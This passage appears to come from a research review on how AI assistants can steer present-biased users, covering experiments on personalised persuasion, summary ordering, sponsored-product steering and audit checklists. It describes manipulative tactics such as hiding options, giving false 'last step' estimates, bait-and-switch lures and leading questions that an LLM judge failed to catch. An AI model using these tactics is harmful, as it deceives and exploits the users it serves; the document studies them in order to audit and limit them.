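|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The manipulative aim raised the rate of harmful shifts by 24 to 30 percentage points, and the strategies did not raise it further. More than a third of the neutral group also shifted towards a harmful financial option, so the manipulation accounts for only part of the 62.3 percent.

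These shifts followed a conversation, so they measure what an assistant can do by talking. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) isolated one part of that influence more carefully. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares before to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with an assistant, and then rank the stocks again. The assistant argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the experimenters had assigned in advance without regard to the participant's own.

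All participants saw the same three stocks and the same evidence, and every assistant went through the same six stages of argument. The experimenters varied two things independently. The assistant matched its style to the participant's personality in half the conversations, and connected its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, such as their job, income or age, in half.

Matching the style had no reliable effect. Connecting the arguments to the participant's life raised the share who changed their ranking, from 35.0 to 59.2 percent. It also raised the average movement towards the assistant's ranking from 0.98 to 1.48. Participants had started about 2.65 away, so they closed roughly 37 percent of the gap without this personalisation and 56 percent with it.

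Participants who received the personalised arguments noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but Rahman and colleagues detected no difference in how correct, trustworthy or intelligent participants thought the assistant was. A company that monitors only satisfaction ratings would therefore have missed the effect.

Every participant talked to an assistant, so the 24-point difference measures the effect of personalising its arguments, not the effect of having an assistant. The personalised arguments didn't detectably change how likely participants said they were to invest in the assistant's top choice, which suggests that a new ranking doesn't necessarily lead to a different investment. Because all the rankings were defensible, the experiment can't show whether anyone ended up worse off.

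An assistant can also influence people through the order in which it presents information. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 participants four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. After reading a product's description, half the participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. The experimenters made positive and negative versions of each summary by rewriting the same text, so both covered the same features. Participants rated the product on five-point scales after each stage.

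For a participant with an average previous rating, Wang and colleagues' coefficients for attitudes imply the following average shifts, in points, in the direction of the summary.

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Putting the summary first roughly doubled its effect. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones, perhaps partly because people who already like a product have more room to move down than up. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and they could undo an impression the summary had created. The table measures the change immediately after the summary appeared, so it doesn't show how much of the difference remained once participants had seen everything.

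Participants underestimated the summaries. They ranked the summaries as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but the summaries influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27 percent. The purchases were hypothetical and made on behalf of a friend, and the rewritten summaries were more one-sided than Amazon's usually are.

None of these three experiments removed an option or measured present bias. Their results concern the values in the task graph rather than the options it contains, because an argument can change how much effort a user expects a task to take or how much they think the goal is worth. This can matter as much as deleting an option when the user is close to a threshold. Alice starts her PhD if she values the degree at 24 but not at 23, so a slightly discouraging assistant could stop her without hiding any options.

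The same distinction applies to assistants that favour sponsored products. Wang and colleagues cite research that found leading language models could steer consumers substantially towards such products. An assistant might do this by praising the sponsored product, listing it first, or leaving out its competitors, and only the last of these is curation. Measuring the total effect on sales wouldn't separate the three. Experimenters would need one group that sees a shorter list with neutral descriptions, another that sees the full list in a different order, and a third that sees the full list with a sales pitch.

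### The dispute over the average nudge

Nudges, also called choice architecture, change how people encounter their options without banning any or significantly changing prices. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges in *The effectiveness of nudging* and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. If half of a comparison group chooses an option, an effect of that size would correspond to about 69 percent choosing it after the nudge.

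They also found that changing the structure of a choice worked better than changing descriptions or supporting people's intentions. Structural changes include setting a default, changing the effort an option requires, and changing the range of options on offer, which is close to curation.

Mertens and colleagues had noticed signs of publication bias, in which studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Maier and colleagues responded the same year that this bias could account for nearly all of the average effect. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report the Maier team's corrected estimate as d = 0.04, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14. By the same conversion, an effect of 0.04 would raise 50 percent to about 52, and 0.14 would raise it to about 56.

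The gap between 69 and 52 percent depends on assumptions about unpublished studies. Maier and colleagues' correction is a strong reason not to expect a typical nudge to move 19 people in a hundred. Some nudges may still work well, because an average near zero can combine many ineffective interventions with a few effective ones. Their evidence was least conclusive for interventions on structure, the group that matters most for curation.

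The task graph gives a reason to expect such variation. Bob's removal of d–e, for example, works only within a narrow range of β. If one participant in twenty falls in that range, the average effect will be tiny even if the prediction is right. A large average effect would not confirm the model either, since people might take the remaining option for reasons unrelated to present bias.

The average effect of a nudge is also a poor guide to the effect of an assistant that chooses a different list for each user, because most field experiments give everyone in a group the same intervention. An assistant that could identify the one participant in twenty would have a large effect on that person and leave the others alone. Identifying that person depends on how well the assistant can measure β, and the parking-fine example suggests that completion dates alone aren't enough.

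### Restricting and dividing work

The experiments that most closely match the theory are on deadlines and locked savings, which remove options that a present-biased person might later regret taking. None of them involved AI assistants.

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, paid 60 people to proofread three texts over three weeks and fined them for lateness. One group had a deadline every week, another had a single deadline at the end, and a third chose their own deadlines. The group with weekly deadlines found the most errors and earned the most, followed by those who chose their own deadlines, and then those with the single deadline.

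This experiment resembles the earlier example of the student with two projects and three weeks. The experimenters changed when participants could submit work without a fine, which adds a cost to the late routes in the task graph. They did not measure β, so they could not check whether the deadlines helped the people the model predicts would benefit. A weekly deadline also reminds people of the work.

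In a field experiment with students reported in *Present-bias, Procrastination and Deadlines* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020), many participants wanted to set their own deadlines, but the deadlines did not appear to increase the proportion of tasks they completed. The model allows for both results, since in the car-washing example a deadline set one day too late had no effect. Without estimates of effort and β, however, the model can fit almost any result after the fact.

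Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) measured a form of present bias in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. They worked with a bank in the Philippines, which offered 710 randomly chosen customers an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings target the customer had set. Twenty-eight percent opened one. After a year, the average savings balance of everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than the control group's.

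Before the offer, the women answered questions about sooner and later rewards. Those whose answers showed more impatience in the near term were more likely to open the account, which fits the theory of commitment devices. The result is weaker evidence about an assistant that removes options without being asked, because the 72 percent who declined the account kept full access to their money.

An assistant can divide a long task into steps in two ways, which the model treats very differently. It can add an option, as when the user who faced a second step of 4 units could do it in two halves, or it can describe the same work in smaller portions. Rai, Sharif and colleagues (2023) tested the second approach in *A Field Experiment on Subgoal Framing to Boost Volunteering*, with 9,108 volunteers at a crisis-counselling organisation. Some received a goal of 200 hours in total, and others a goal of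 4 hours a week or 8 hours every two weeks.

The smaller goals increased volunteering by about 8 percent over twelve weeks. Every volunteer could work the same hours as before, so a task graph containing only the options and their effort would predict no change. If an assistant added a shorter step and also described the work in smaller portions, either change might help, and it would take separate tests to know which one did.

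### An experiment on the task graph itself

None of these experiments tests the task graph's predictions with an AI assistant. The closest ones either restrict options or use an assistant, but not both. A direct test is feasible, and it should focus on a prediction that rival explanations don't share. One such prediction is that people are more likely to start a project when the list includes a lure, an option that they later reject.

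The certificate example worked at β = 1/2, which few participants are likely to have. The following version works at more typical values. Participants do tedious computer work for a payment that is worth 100 minutes of such work to them, and the payment arrives on Thursday if they finish. On Monday, they register and do 9 minutes of preparation. They can then finish in either of two ways:

- One session of 85 minutes on Tuesday.
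- A session of 30 minutes on Tuesday and another of 60 minutes on Wednesday.

Half the participants see both ways, and the other half see only the two sessions. The task graph predicts the following for a naive participant.

| Participant's β | Both ways listed | Only the two sessions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Never begins | Never begins |
| From 0.6 to 0.75 | Registers, then quits | Never begins |
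| From 0.75 to 0.9 | Finishes in two sessions | Never begins |
| Above 0.9 | Finishes | Finishes in two sessions |

At β = 0.8, for example, the payment seems worth 80 minutes of work. With the single session, the whole project seems to take 9 + 0.8 · 85 = 77 minutes, so the participant registers. On Tuesday, that session would take a full 85 minutes, while the two shorter ones seem to take 30 + 0.8 · 60 = 78. The participant switches to the shorter sessions and finishes after 99 minutes of work. If the list had contained only those two sessions, the project would have seemed to take 81 minutes and the participant would have declined.

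Suppose β follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If both ways are listed, the share of participants who start would then rise from 46 to 92 percent, and the share who finish would rise from 46 to 74 percent. About 50 participants in each group would be enough to detect the difference in finishing. Real behaviour will be noisier, and if the share who finish rose by only 10 points, the experimenter would need about 390 in each group.

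The experimenter should measure each participant's β some weeks earlier, in a real-effort experiment with similar work, and ask participants before they register which way they expect to finish. If the model is right, the extra finishers will come mainly from people with β between 0.75 and 0.9. It also predicts that naive participants in that range will say they expect to finish in the single session and then not do it.

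A third group would see the two sessions plus a single 95-minute session. This extra option takes longer than the two sessions combined, so the model predicts that it will not affect who starts. If it raises the number of people who start as much as the 85-minute session does, the reason is probably that people like having a choice, not that they are present-biased.

The calculation treats 85 minutes in one sitting as 85 times as unpleasant as one minute. But people get tired, so the experimenter would first have to measure how unpleasant each session is for participants who do it immediately, then adjust the lengths so that each session is as unpleasant as intended. Otherwise, a preference for two sessions might reflect fatigue.

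The experimenter would deliver each list as a plain web page, through an assistant that uses exactly the same words, or through an assistant that is free to argue for finishing in two sessions. The options would always appear in random order. Comparing the page with the assistant limited to the page's wording would show whether people respond differently to a list because an AI system supplied it. Comparing the two assistants would show how much argument adds, and comparing different lists delivered the same way would show the effect of curation alone.

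Another group could test what happens when the assistant is candid. Its members would see both ways of finishing and a truthful statement that most people who plan the single session end up doing the two shorter ones. If they believe this applies to them, those with β below 0.9 should decline to start, as they would if the single session were missing. If they start anyway, disclosure does not protect people from this kind of steering.

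## Applying the results to deployed assistants

Even if people in such an experiment behaved exactly as the task graph predicts, an assistant in everyday use would differ from the principal that Belova and colleagues describe, who edits the whole set of options once, before the user starts. Some differences make the assistant weaker, and others make it stronger.

### Which way the assumptions err

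The principal in the model can delete an option outright, but when an assistant leaves an option off a list, the user can still take it if they know about it or find it elsewhere. The model therefore overstates the power of an assistant that only composes lists, especially its power to help. The options that trap a present-biased user are mostly ones that everybody knows, such as putting the job off or typing in rough totals, and the assistant can't remove those by failing to mention them. It can, however, hide an easy route that the user has never heard of. To help as the instructor's deadline helped the student, the assistant needs real control over the options, such as a lock that the user has asked for.

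Hiding options works only while the user doesn't suspect it. A user with β = 1/2 accepts a 10.5-hour path towards a reward worth 12 because the assistant has hidden a one-hour route. If they knew the route existed, they would be willing to spend five hours looking for it. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a platform doesn't know the user's tastes and wants to guarantee itself the largest possible share of the profit it could have made if it did. If the user may leave for an alternative of unknown value, hiding items is never the best policy, because a hidden item may be the only one that would have kept the user. If the user knows nothing about the hidden items and stays whatever happens, the platform should show only the item it profits from most.

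The model also assumes that the user knows every option and how long each one takes. But people often ask an assistant for time estimates, so it can also steer them by giving false ones, which the theorems don't cover. Suppose β is 1/2 and the reward is worth 12 hours of work, so the user perceives it as worth 6. With accurate estimates, a user who has only one route and is free to quit never spends more than 12 hours. But if the assistant says before every 6-hour step that it is the last one, the user accepts each step and has spent 18 hours after three of them. This works until the user stops believing the estimates.

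An assistant can also harm users by being honestly too optimistic. If it understates all the later work by 30 percent, a user with the average β for effort, 0.88, compares routes as if their β were 0.7 · 0.88, or about 0.62. That is low enough for the user to fall into the late crunch on the tax return and to postpone the 8-unit job endlessly. With accurate estimates, this user would do neither. In this respect the model understates how much an assistant can help or harm, since accurate estimates are among the most useful things an assistant can provide.

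Nor does the user in the model ever ignore the assistant or resent it. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, study users who accept each suggestion only with some probability α and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. In their example, going left earns a safe 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced user goes left and gets 0.5. The best plan is to go right twice, but if the assistant suggests it, the user's average result is

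(1 − α)/2 + α².

The user goes left with probability 1 − α and otherwise reaches the second choice. There, the user follows the assistant's advice with probability α and guesses the rest of the time, earning α on average from that choice. Overall, the user earns 0.74 on average when α = 0.8 and 0.44 when α = 0.3, so a user who usually ignores the advice would do better without it. The advice helps only if α is above 1/2.

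Dieckow and Murena's remedy is to plan for the user's likely refusals. In a simulated navigation task, an assistant that did so got better results than one that always suggested the ideal step, especially when α was low. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would comply. In another test, each suggestion made the simulated user less willing to comply, and the assistant could stay silent. The assistant learned to save its advice for the critical moments. These tests show that a plan that relies on perfect compliance, as most of the plans in the theorems do, can backfire. They don't show how quickly real people lose patience, because the simulated users followed simple rules that Dieckow and Murena chose.

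Assuming a fixed graph can overstate or understate how far an assistant can steer a user. A user's circumstances change while they work, which may make a carefully balanced list stop working. But an assistant that talks to the user every day can also change the list every day. In the certificate example, the single session worked as a lure only if it took between 6 and 8 hours, because the user would have been tempted to take a shorter one. An assistant that can withdraw the session after the user registers can use a bait and switch without careful calculation, because the advertised session can be any length up to 8 hours. For example, the user registers for a 4-hour session, learns that it is no longer available, and goes on with the two sessions that take 9 hours.

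Finally, the theorems measure intervention by the number of edits, which is a poor measure of influence. Leaving one template off a list added more than a thousand units of effort for the student with the doubling homework, but removing all three steps of Alice's least-effort route after *a* has no more effect than removing one of them. The count also depends on how finely someone draws the graph, since one long task may appear as a single arrow or as ten. A limit on the number of hidden options would therefore protect users poorly.

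### Whether hardness protects users

Belova and colleagues proved that choosing the best few removals is NP-hard, but most lists of options are short, and on a short list a computer can try every small set of removals. The hardness result therefore doesn't usually prevent an assistant from working out how to exploit its users.

An assistant needs only a list that produces the outcome it wants, even if a better list exists. Suppose there are 1,000 options, the assistant may remove three, and removing one particular option is enough to produce that outcome, whatever else it removes. About 3 in every 1,000 sets of three contain that option, so 1,000 random trials on a simulated user will find a suitable set with a probability of about 95 percent. If the assistant must remove two particular options, it needs about half a million trials for the same probability. If all three removals must be exactly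 right, random search is impractical, and even a full search takes about 166 million simulations.

So hardness gives some protection against schemes that need many specific changes to fit together, but almost none against simple ones, such as hiding the student's template.

An assistant with a million users can also learn to steer them without simulations, by showing slightly different lists to different people and keeping whichever lists produce the intended outcome. It will learn what works on common kinds of users first, and it doesn't need a theory of present bias to do so.

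The hardness of the search is a bigger problem for an auditor than for the assistant. If the auditor also tries 1,000 random sets and finds no harmful one, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 sets in 1,000 are harmful. But with 166 million sets in total, up to about half a million could still be harmful. Making the options more numerous and interconnected to defeat the assistant's search would make the auditor's job even harder.

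Several good alternatives that share no steps protect a user better than the computational hardness of the assistant's calculation does, and they would still protect the user if that calculation were easy.

### Training an assistant by refusing it

The task graph describes a single project, but people use the same assistant repeatedly. It may learn from what they do, so they have some power over it too. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how much foresight a user needs to use that power.

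In this model, an algorithm offers one item at a time and is designed to keep the user engaged for as long as possible. The user's deliberate side (system 2) decides whether to engage, and an impulsive side (system 1) then decides for how long. One of the two kinds of item holds every user's attention longer. Some users also get more value from it, but others would be better off with the less absorbing kind. The algorithm isn't told which type a user is, so it starts with an estimate based on each type's share of all users and updates it after every acceptance or refusal.

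One of Shirali's examples is a chatbot that charges for each call. A student benefits from a long conversation, but an engineer wants a quick answer. Suppose a long conversation takes the engineer 30 minutes and is worth 8 to her, while a short answer takes 15 minutes and is worth 10. If she always accepts the long conversation, the chatbot earns more by offering it than by offering the short answer. She has to accept it less than half the time to make it the less profitable offer, because it lasts twice as long.

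If most users are like the student, the chatbot begins with long conversations for everyone. The engineer can accept them for good and get 8 each time. Or she can refuse once, get nothing, and receive short answers worth 10 from then on, since the students never refuse. If she multiplies the value of each further interaction by γ, refusing is better when γ · 10 is more than 8. Shirali restates this condition as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of interactions the user takes into account. For the user to succeed, the horizon has to be longer than

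r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)),

where r(b) is the value of the item that is better for the user and r(a) the value of the more absorbing one. The engineer has to look more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions ahead. Over 100 interactions, refusing once gives her 990 in total and never refusing gives her 800.

If a long conversation were worth 9.5 to her, she would have to look 20 interactions ahead, though she would lose much less by giving in. If there were enough users like her, she would need no foresight, because the chatbot would offer short answers from the start to avoid too many refusals. The work it takes to train an assistant therefore depends on who else uses it.

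Shirali's user discounts the future at a constant rate. A present-biased user faces an extra difficulty, because they can put off refusing. Suppose the engineer is naive and has no other impatience. If she refuses now, she loses 8 today and gets short answers one interaction sooner than if she refused next time. She refuses now only if β · 10 is more than 8, so β must be above 0.8, however many interactions lie ahead. If β is lower, she accepts the long conversation every time, always intending to refuse the next one. The average β was 0.88 for effort but 0.75 for everything other than money, so an average user could fall on either side of 0.8.

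A small button that signals a lack of interest makes it easier for the user to train the algorithm, even if pressing it takes some effort. The user can then partly enjoy the absorbing item and still tell the algorithm not to offer it again. If pressing the button reduces the engineer's utility by 1, Shirali's formula reduces the horizon she needs from 5 interactions to 3.5. The effort makes the signal more credible, because not everybody would send it.

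The analysis is entirely theoretical and assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. Someone who doesn't know that refusals train the assistant is in a weaker position than Shirali's least patient user, who at least understands the choice.

### Learning from impulsive choices

A system that learns from people's choices may mistake present bias for preference. When Alice reaches d, she picks project e, which raises her total effort by 4. An assistant that treats this choice as a preference will suggest e to her earlier next time. If a user presses "remind me tomorrow" five times, the same assistant will learn to put that button first.

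Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe this problem with two numbers for every item. Enrichment is what the user really gets out of it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. The user picks the item with the highest choice score,

λ · enrichment + (1 − λ) · temptation,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and is low for an impulsive user. One of the available options is always something outside the platform. The following table uses their examples with illustrative numbers and λ = 1/4.

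| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational video | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Outside option: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Outside option: studying for an exam | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

A system that learns from clicks will recommend the cat videos. A system that recommends whatever is best for the user will choose the informational video, but a user who would otherwise gamble will ignore it and gamble. The science show is the right recommendation for this user because it is the most enriching option they would choose over gambling. For a student who should be studying, the informational video is the right recommendation because it is too dull to distract them.

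Adding an option can harm the user in this model, even though the user is free to ignore it. If the platform adds the cat videos to a list with the science show, the user switches to them and gets an enrichment of 1 instead of 5. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, the single item with the highest expected enrichment, given what the user might otherwise do. The platform therefore has to know what people do when they aren't using it.

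One proposed method estimates enrichment from ratings, assuming that people are less impulsive when they rate something than when they choose it. In a simulation with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method produced more enrichment than systems based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the outside options were tempting and of little value, the systems based on clicks beat those based on ratings, but only because they kept people away from something worse.

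The method did best again in a test with real ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating website. The data did not record which films users had turned down, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices. They then fitted their model to the data and used the fitted model to simulate users choosing films. The test therefore shows only that the method works if the model describes people's behavior accurately.

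A present-biased user makes good plans for next week, so an assistant can ask for the user's choice in advance and hold the user to it. In Anwar and colleagues' model of temptation, by contrast, the appeal belongs to the item, and the user has no plan for the assistant to enforce. An assistant would need to identify whether a user's problem is present bias or temptation before choosing between a commitment device and a less tempting list.

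### Steering with questions

An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks, without removing any options. In the model of Banchio and colleagues, the user doesn't yet know the options. Each question divides them into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average value. Suppose four restaurants are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the user, and the platform earns most from the one worth 6. It asks, "Do you want this one, or something else?" The other three are worth 4.7 on average, so the user picks the restaurant worth 6 and never learns about the one worth 10.

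Even a platform that knew the user's tastes could sell any option of at least average value, here the restaurants worth 10 and 6, but none below the average. A platform that doesn't know them can choose the first item to offer at random, which guarantees it, on average, at least 1/(n − 1) of what it would have earned with full knowledge, where n is the number of options. For four restaurants, that is a third. The user never wishes they had picked a different group from the ones on offer, but can still miss the best restaurant. Real users often know more than the user in this model, and would ask what "something else" means.

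Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested a related tactic with language models and simulated shoppers. Each shopper had a fixed, private set of preferences and chose between two products. One was better on one feature, the other was better on another, and they were equal on a third. An assistant asked the shopper which of two features mattered more, and a separate program, which didn't know about any sponsorship, recommended a product on the basis of the honest answer. Li gave the assistant that asked the question one of three instructions:

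- Ask about a useful difference between the products.
- Stay helpful, but know that the platform benefits if the shopper picks the sponsored product.
- Ask about the sponsored product's best feature, and leave out its rival's best feature.

The test used 20 shopping situations, each run twice so that each product was the sponsored one once, for 40 cases in total. Recommenders picked the sponsored product in 40 percent of cases under both the neutral instruction and the mild incentive, and in 70 percent when the assistant was told to omit the rival's strength. That instruction made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

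The null result for the mild incentive is only partly reassuring, because finding no change in 20 separate situations is still compatible with an effect in as many as one in seven. All the situations also had the same simple structure, and Li invented the shoppers' preferences. The harmful instruction was explicit, so the experiment shows that the tactic works on a recommender that reasons sensibly from the information it receives, but not that any shopping assistant uses it. Li cites two experiments by others, with 2,012 real participants, in which a persuasive assistant made people more likely to choose sponsored e-books.

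The experiment also shows how difficult it is to detect such steering afterwards. In one example, a shopper looking for headphones says that comfort matters more than battery life, and the recommender picks the more comfortable pair. The transcript is the same whether the shopper cares most about comfort, and is well served, or cares most about a feature that nobody asked about and on which the other pair is much better.

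Li had another language model judge 20 of the manipulated conversations. It rated every recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said, including five that were clearly worse for the shopper. But when the judge checked whether the assistant's question had covered the main trade-off, it flagged all 20. Auditors should therefore examine what the assistant failed to ask. In this test, adding one neutral question removed nearly all the harm.

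### Limiting influence relative to a baseline

If counting edits is a poor way to limit an assistant's influence, a regulator could instead limit how far the user ends up from where they would otherwise have been. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose such a limit for influence on what people want. They compare the user's expected preferences under the assistant with those under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They cap the distance between the two at every moment, and also cap the sum of the distances over the whole period.

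Suppose an assistant raises the share of free time a user wants to spend on short videos from 30 to 32 percent, and the share stays there for 50 weeks. That uses up 2 points of the budget every week, or 100 in total. Counting a lasting change again each week makes sense if the user lives with it each week, but then the budget has to grow with the length of the period. As Kanwal and Tran define it, the maximum at any moment limits the size of the gap, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. An assistant could therefore use up the whole allowance in a single day. Because the formula compares averages, it would register no influence from an assistant that was equally likely to push the user 20 points up or down.

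A more basic problem is that a limit on changes in preferences would not apply to curation. When Bob removes d–e from the task graph, Alice's preferences don't change. Her β, costs and reward stay the same, and only her behavior changes. The comparison therefore has to cover what people do and the costs they incur.

Researchers who study social media have proposed comparisons closer to this. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) introduces "decision robustness", a standard under which two ways of filtering count as similar if nobody could reliably tell from users' later decisions which one was used. An auditor can't and shouldn't observe those decisions, such as whether someone gets vaccinated, so the audit has to work from the content. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) applies the idea by comparing the platform's feed with a baseline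 feed that the user determines, and finds that such an audit need not make the platform perform worse. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) also considers a rule requiring the platform to show similar feeds, over a given period, to users who differ only in one characteristic, such as gender.

That rule could apply to assistants, with present bias as the characteristic. Two users with the same task would have to see similar options even if the assistant had inferred that one was more biased. This would stop an assistant from showing lures only to the users most likely to fall for them. It would also stop it from offering a tighter deadline only to users who need one, unless the rule made an exception for restrictions that users request.

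Applying a standard based on similar content would be harder. Two lists that share 99 of their 100 options look almost the same, but they lead to very different results if only one includes the student's template. An auditor would have to predict the decisions with a model of the user, which requires estimates of β and effort that are hard to obtain.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Left alone, the user with the 8-unit job postpones it five times and spends 23 units on something worth 20. If that is the baseline, a strict limit on departures from it would prevent the assistant from helping. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when existing habits, such as an addiction, are harmful. One answer is to set a tight limit on how much worse off the assistant may leave a user and a looser one on how much it may change their behaviour in ways they asked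 for.

### A checklist for judging one assistant

The following questions apply to one assistant and one kind of task, such as filing taxes or closing an account. The most informative evidence is a randomised comparison between people who use the assistant and people who see the full list of options, because it measures the assistant's effect without anyone having to know the user's β or solve a hard problem.

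| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| What do users do without the assistant's selection? | A random group that sees every option, with the share who finish, the hours they spend and the losses of those who quit |
| Which options does it leave out, and could users find them? | A log of all the options it considered, and a test of how long users take to find a missing one |
| Are its estimates of effort accurate? | Predicted and actual hours for each option, checked for errors that favour options the operator profits from |
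| Does it change its questions or its list to suit a sponsor? | Repeated runs in which only the sponsor changes, with a record of what the assistant did not ask |
| What does it learn from? | The training objective, and a comparison of users' choices with their own ratings some days later |
| Who loses? | Results for users with different measured values of β, since an average gain can hide losses among the most biased |
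| Would its selection still work if it explained it? | A random group that gets a truthful explanation, including what most people in their position end up doing |
| Can users correct it? | The number of refusals before it stops offering an unwanted option, and whether there is a simpler way to tell it |
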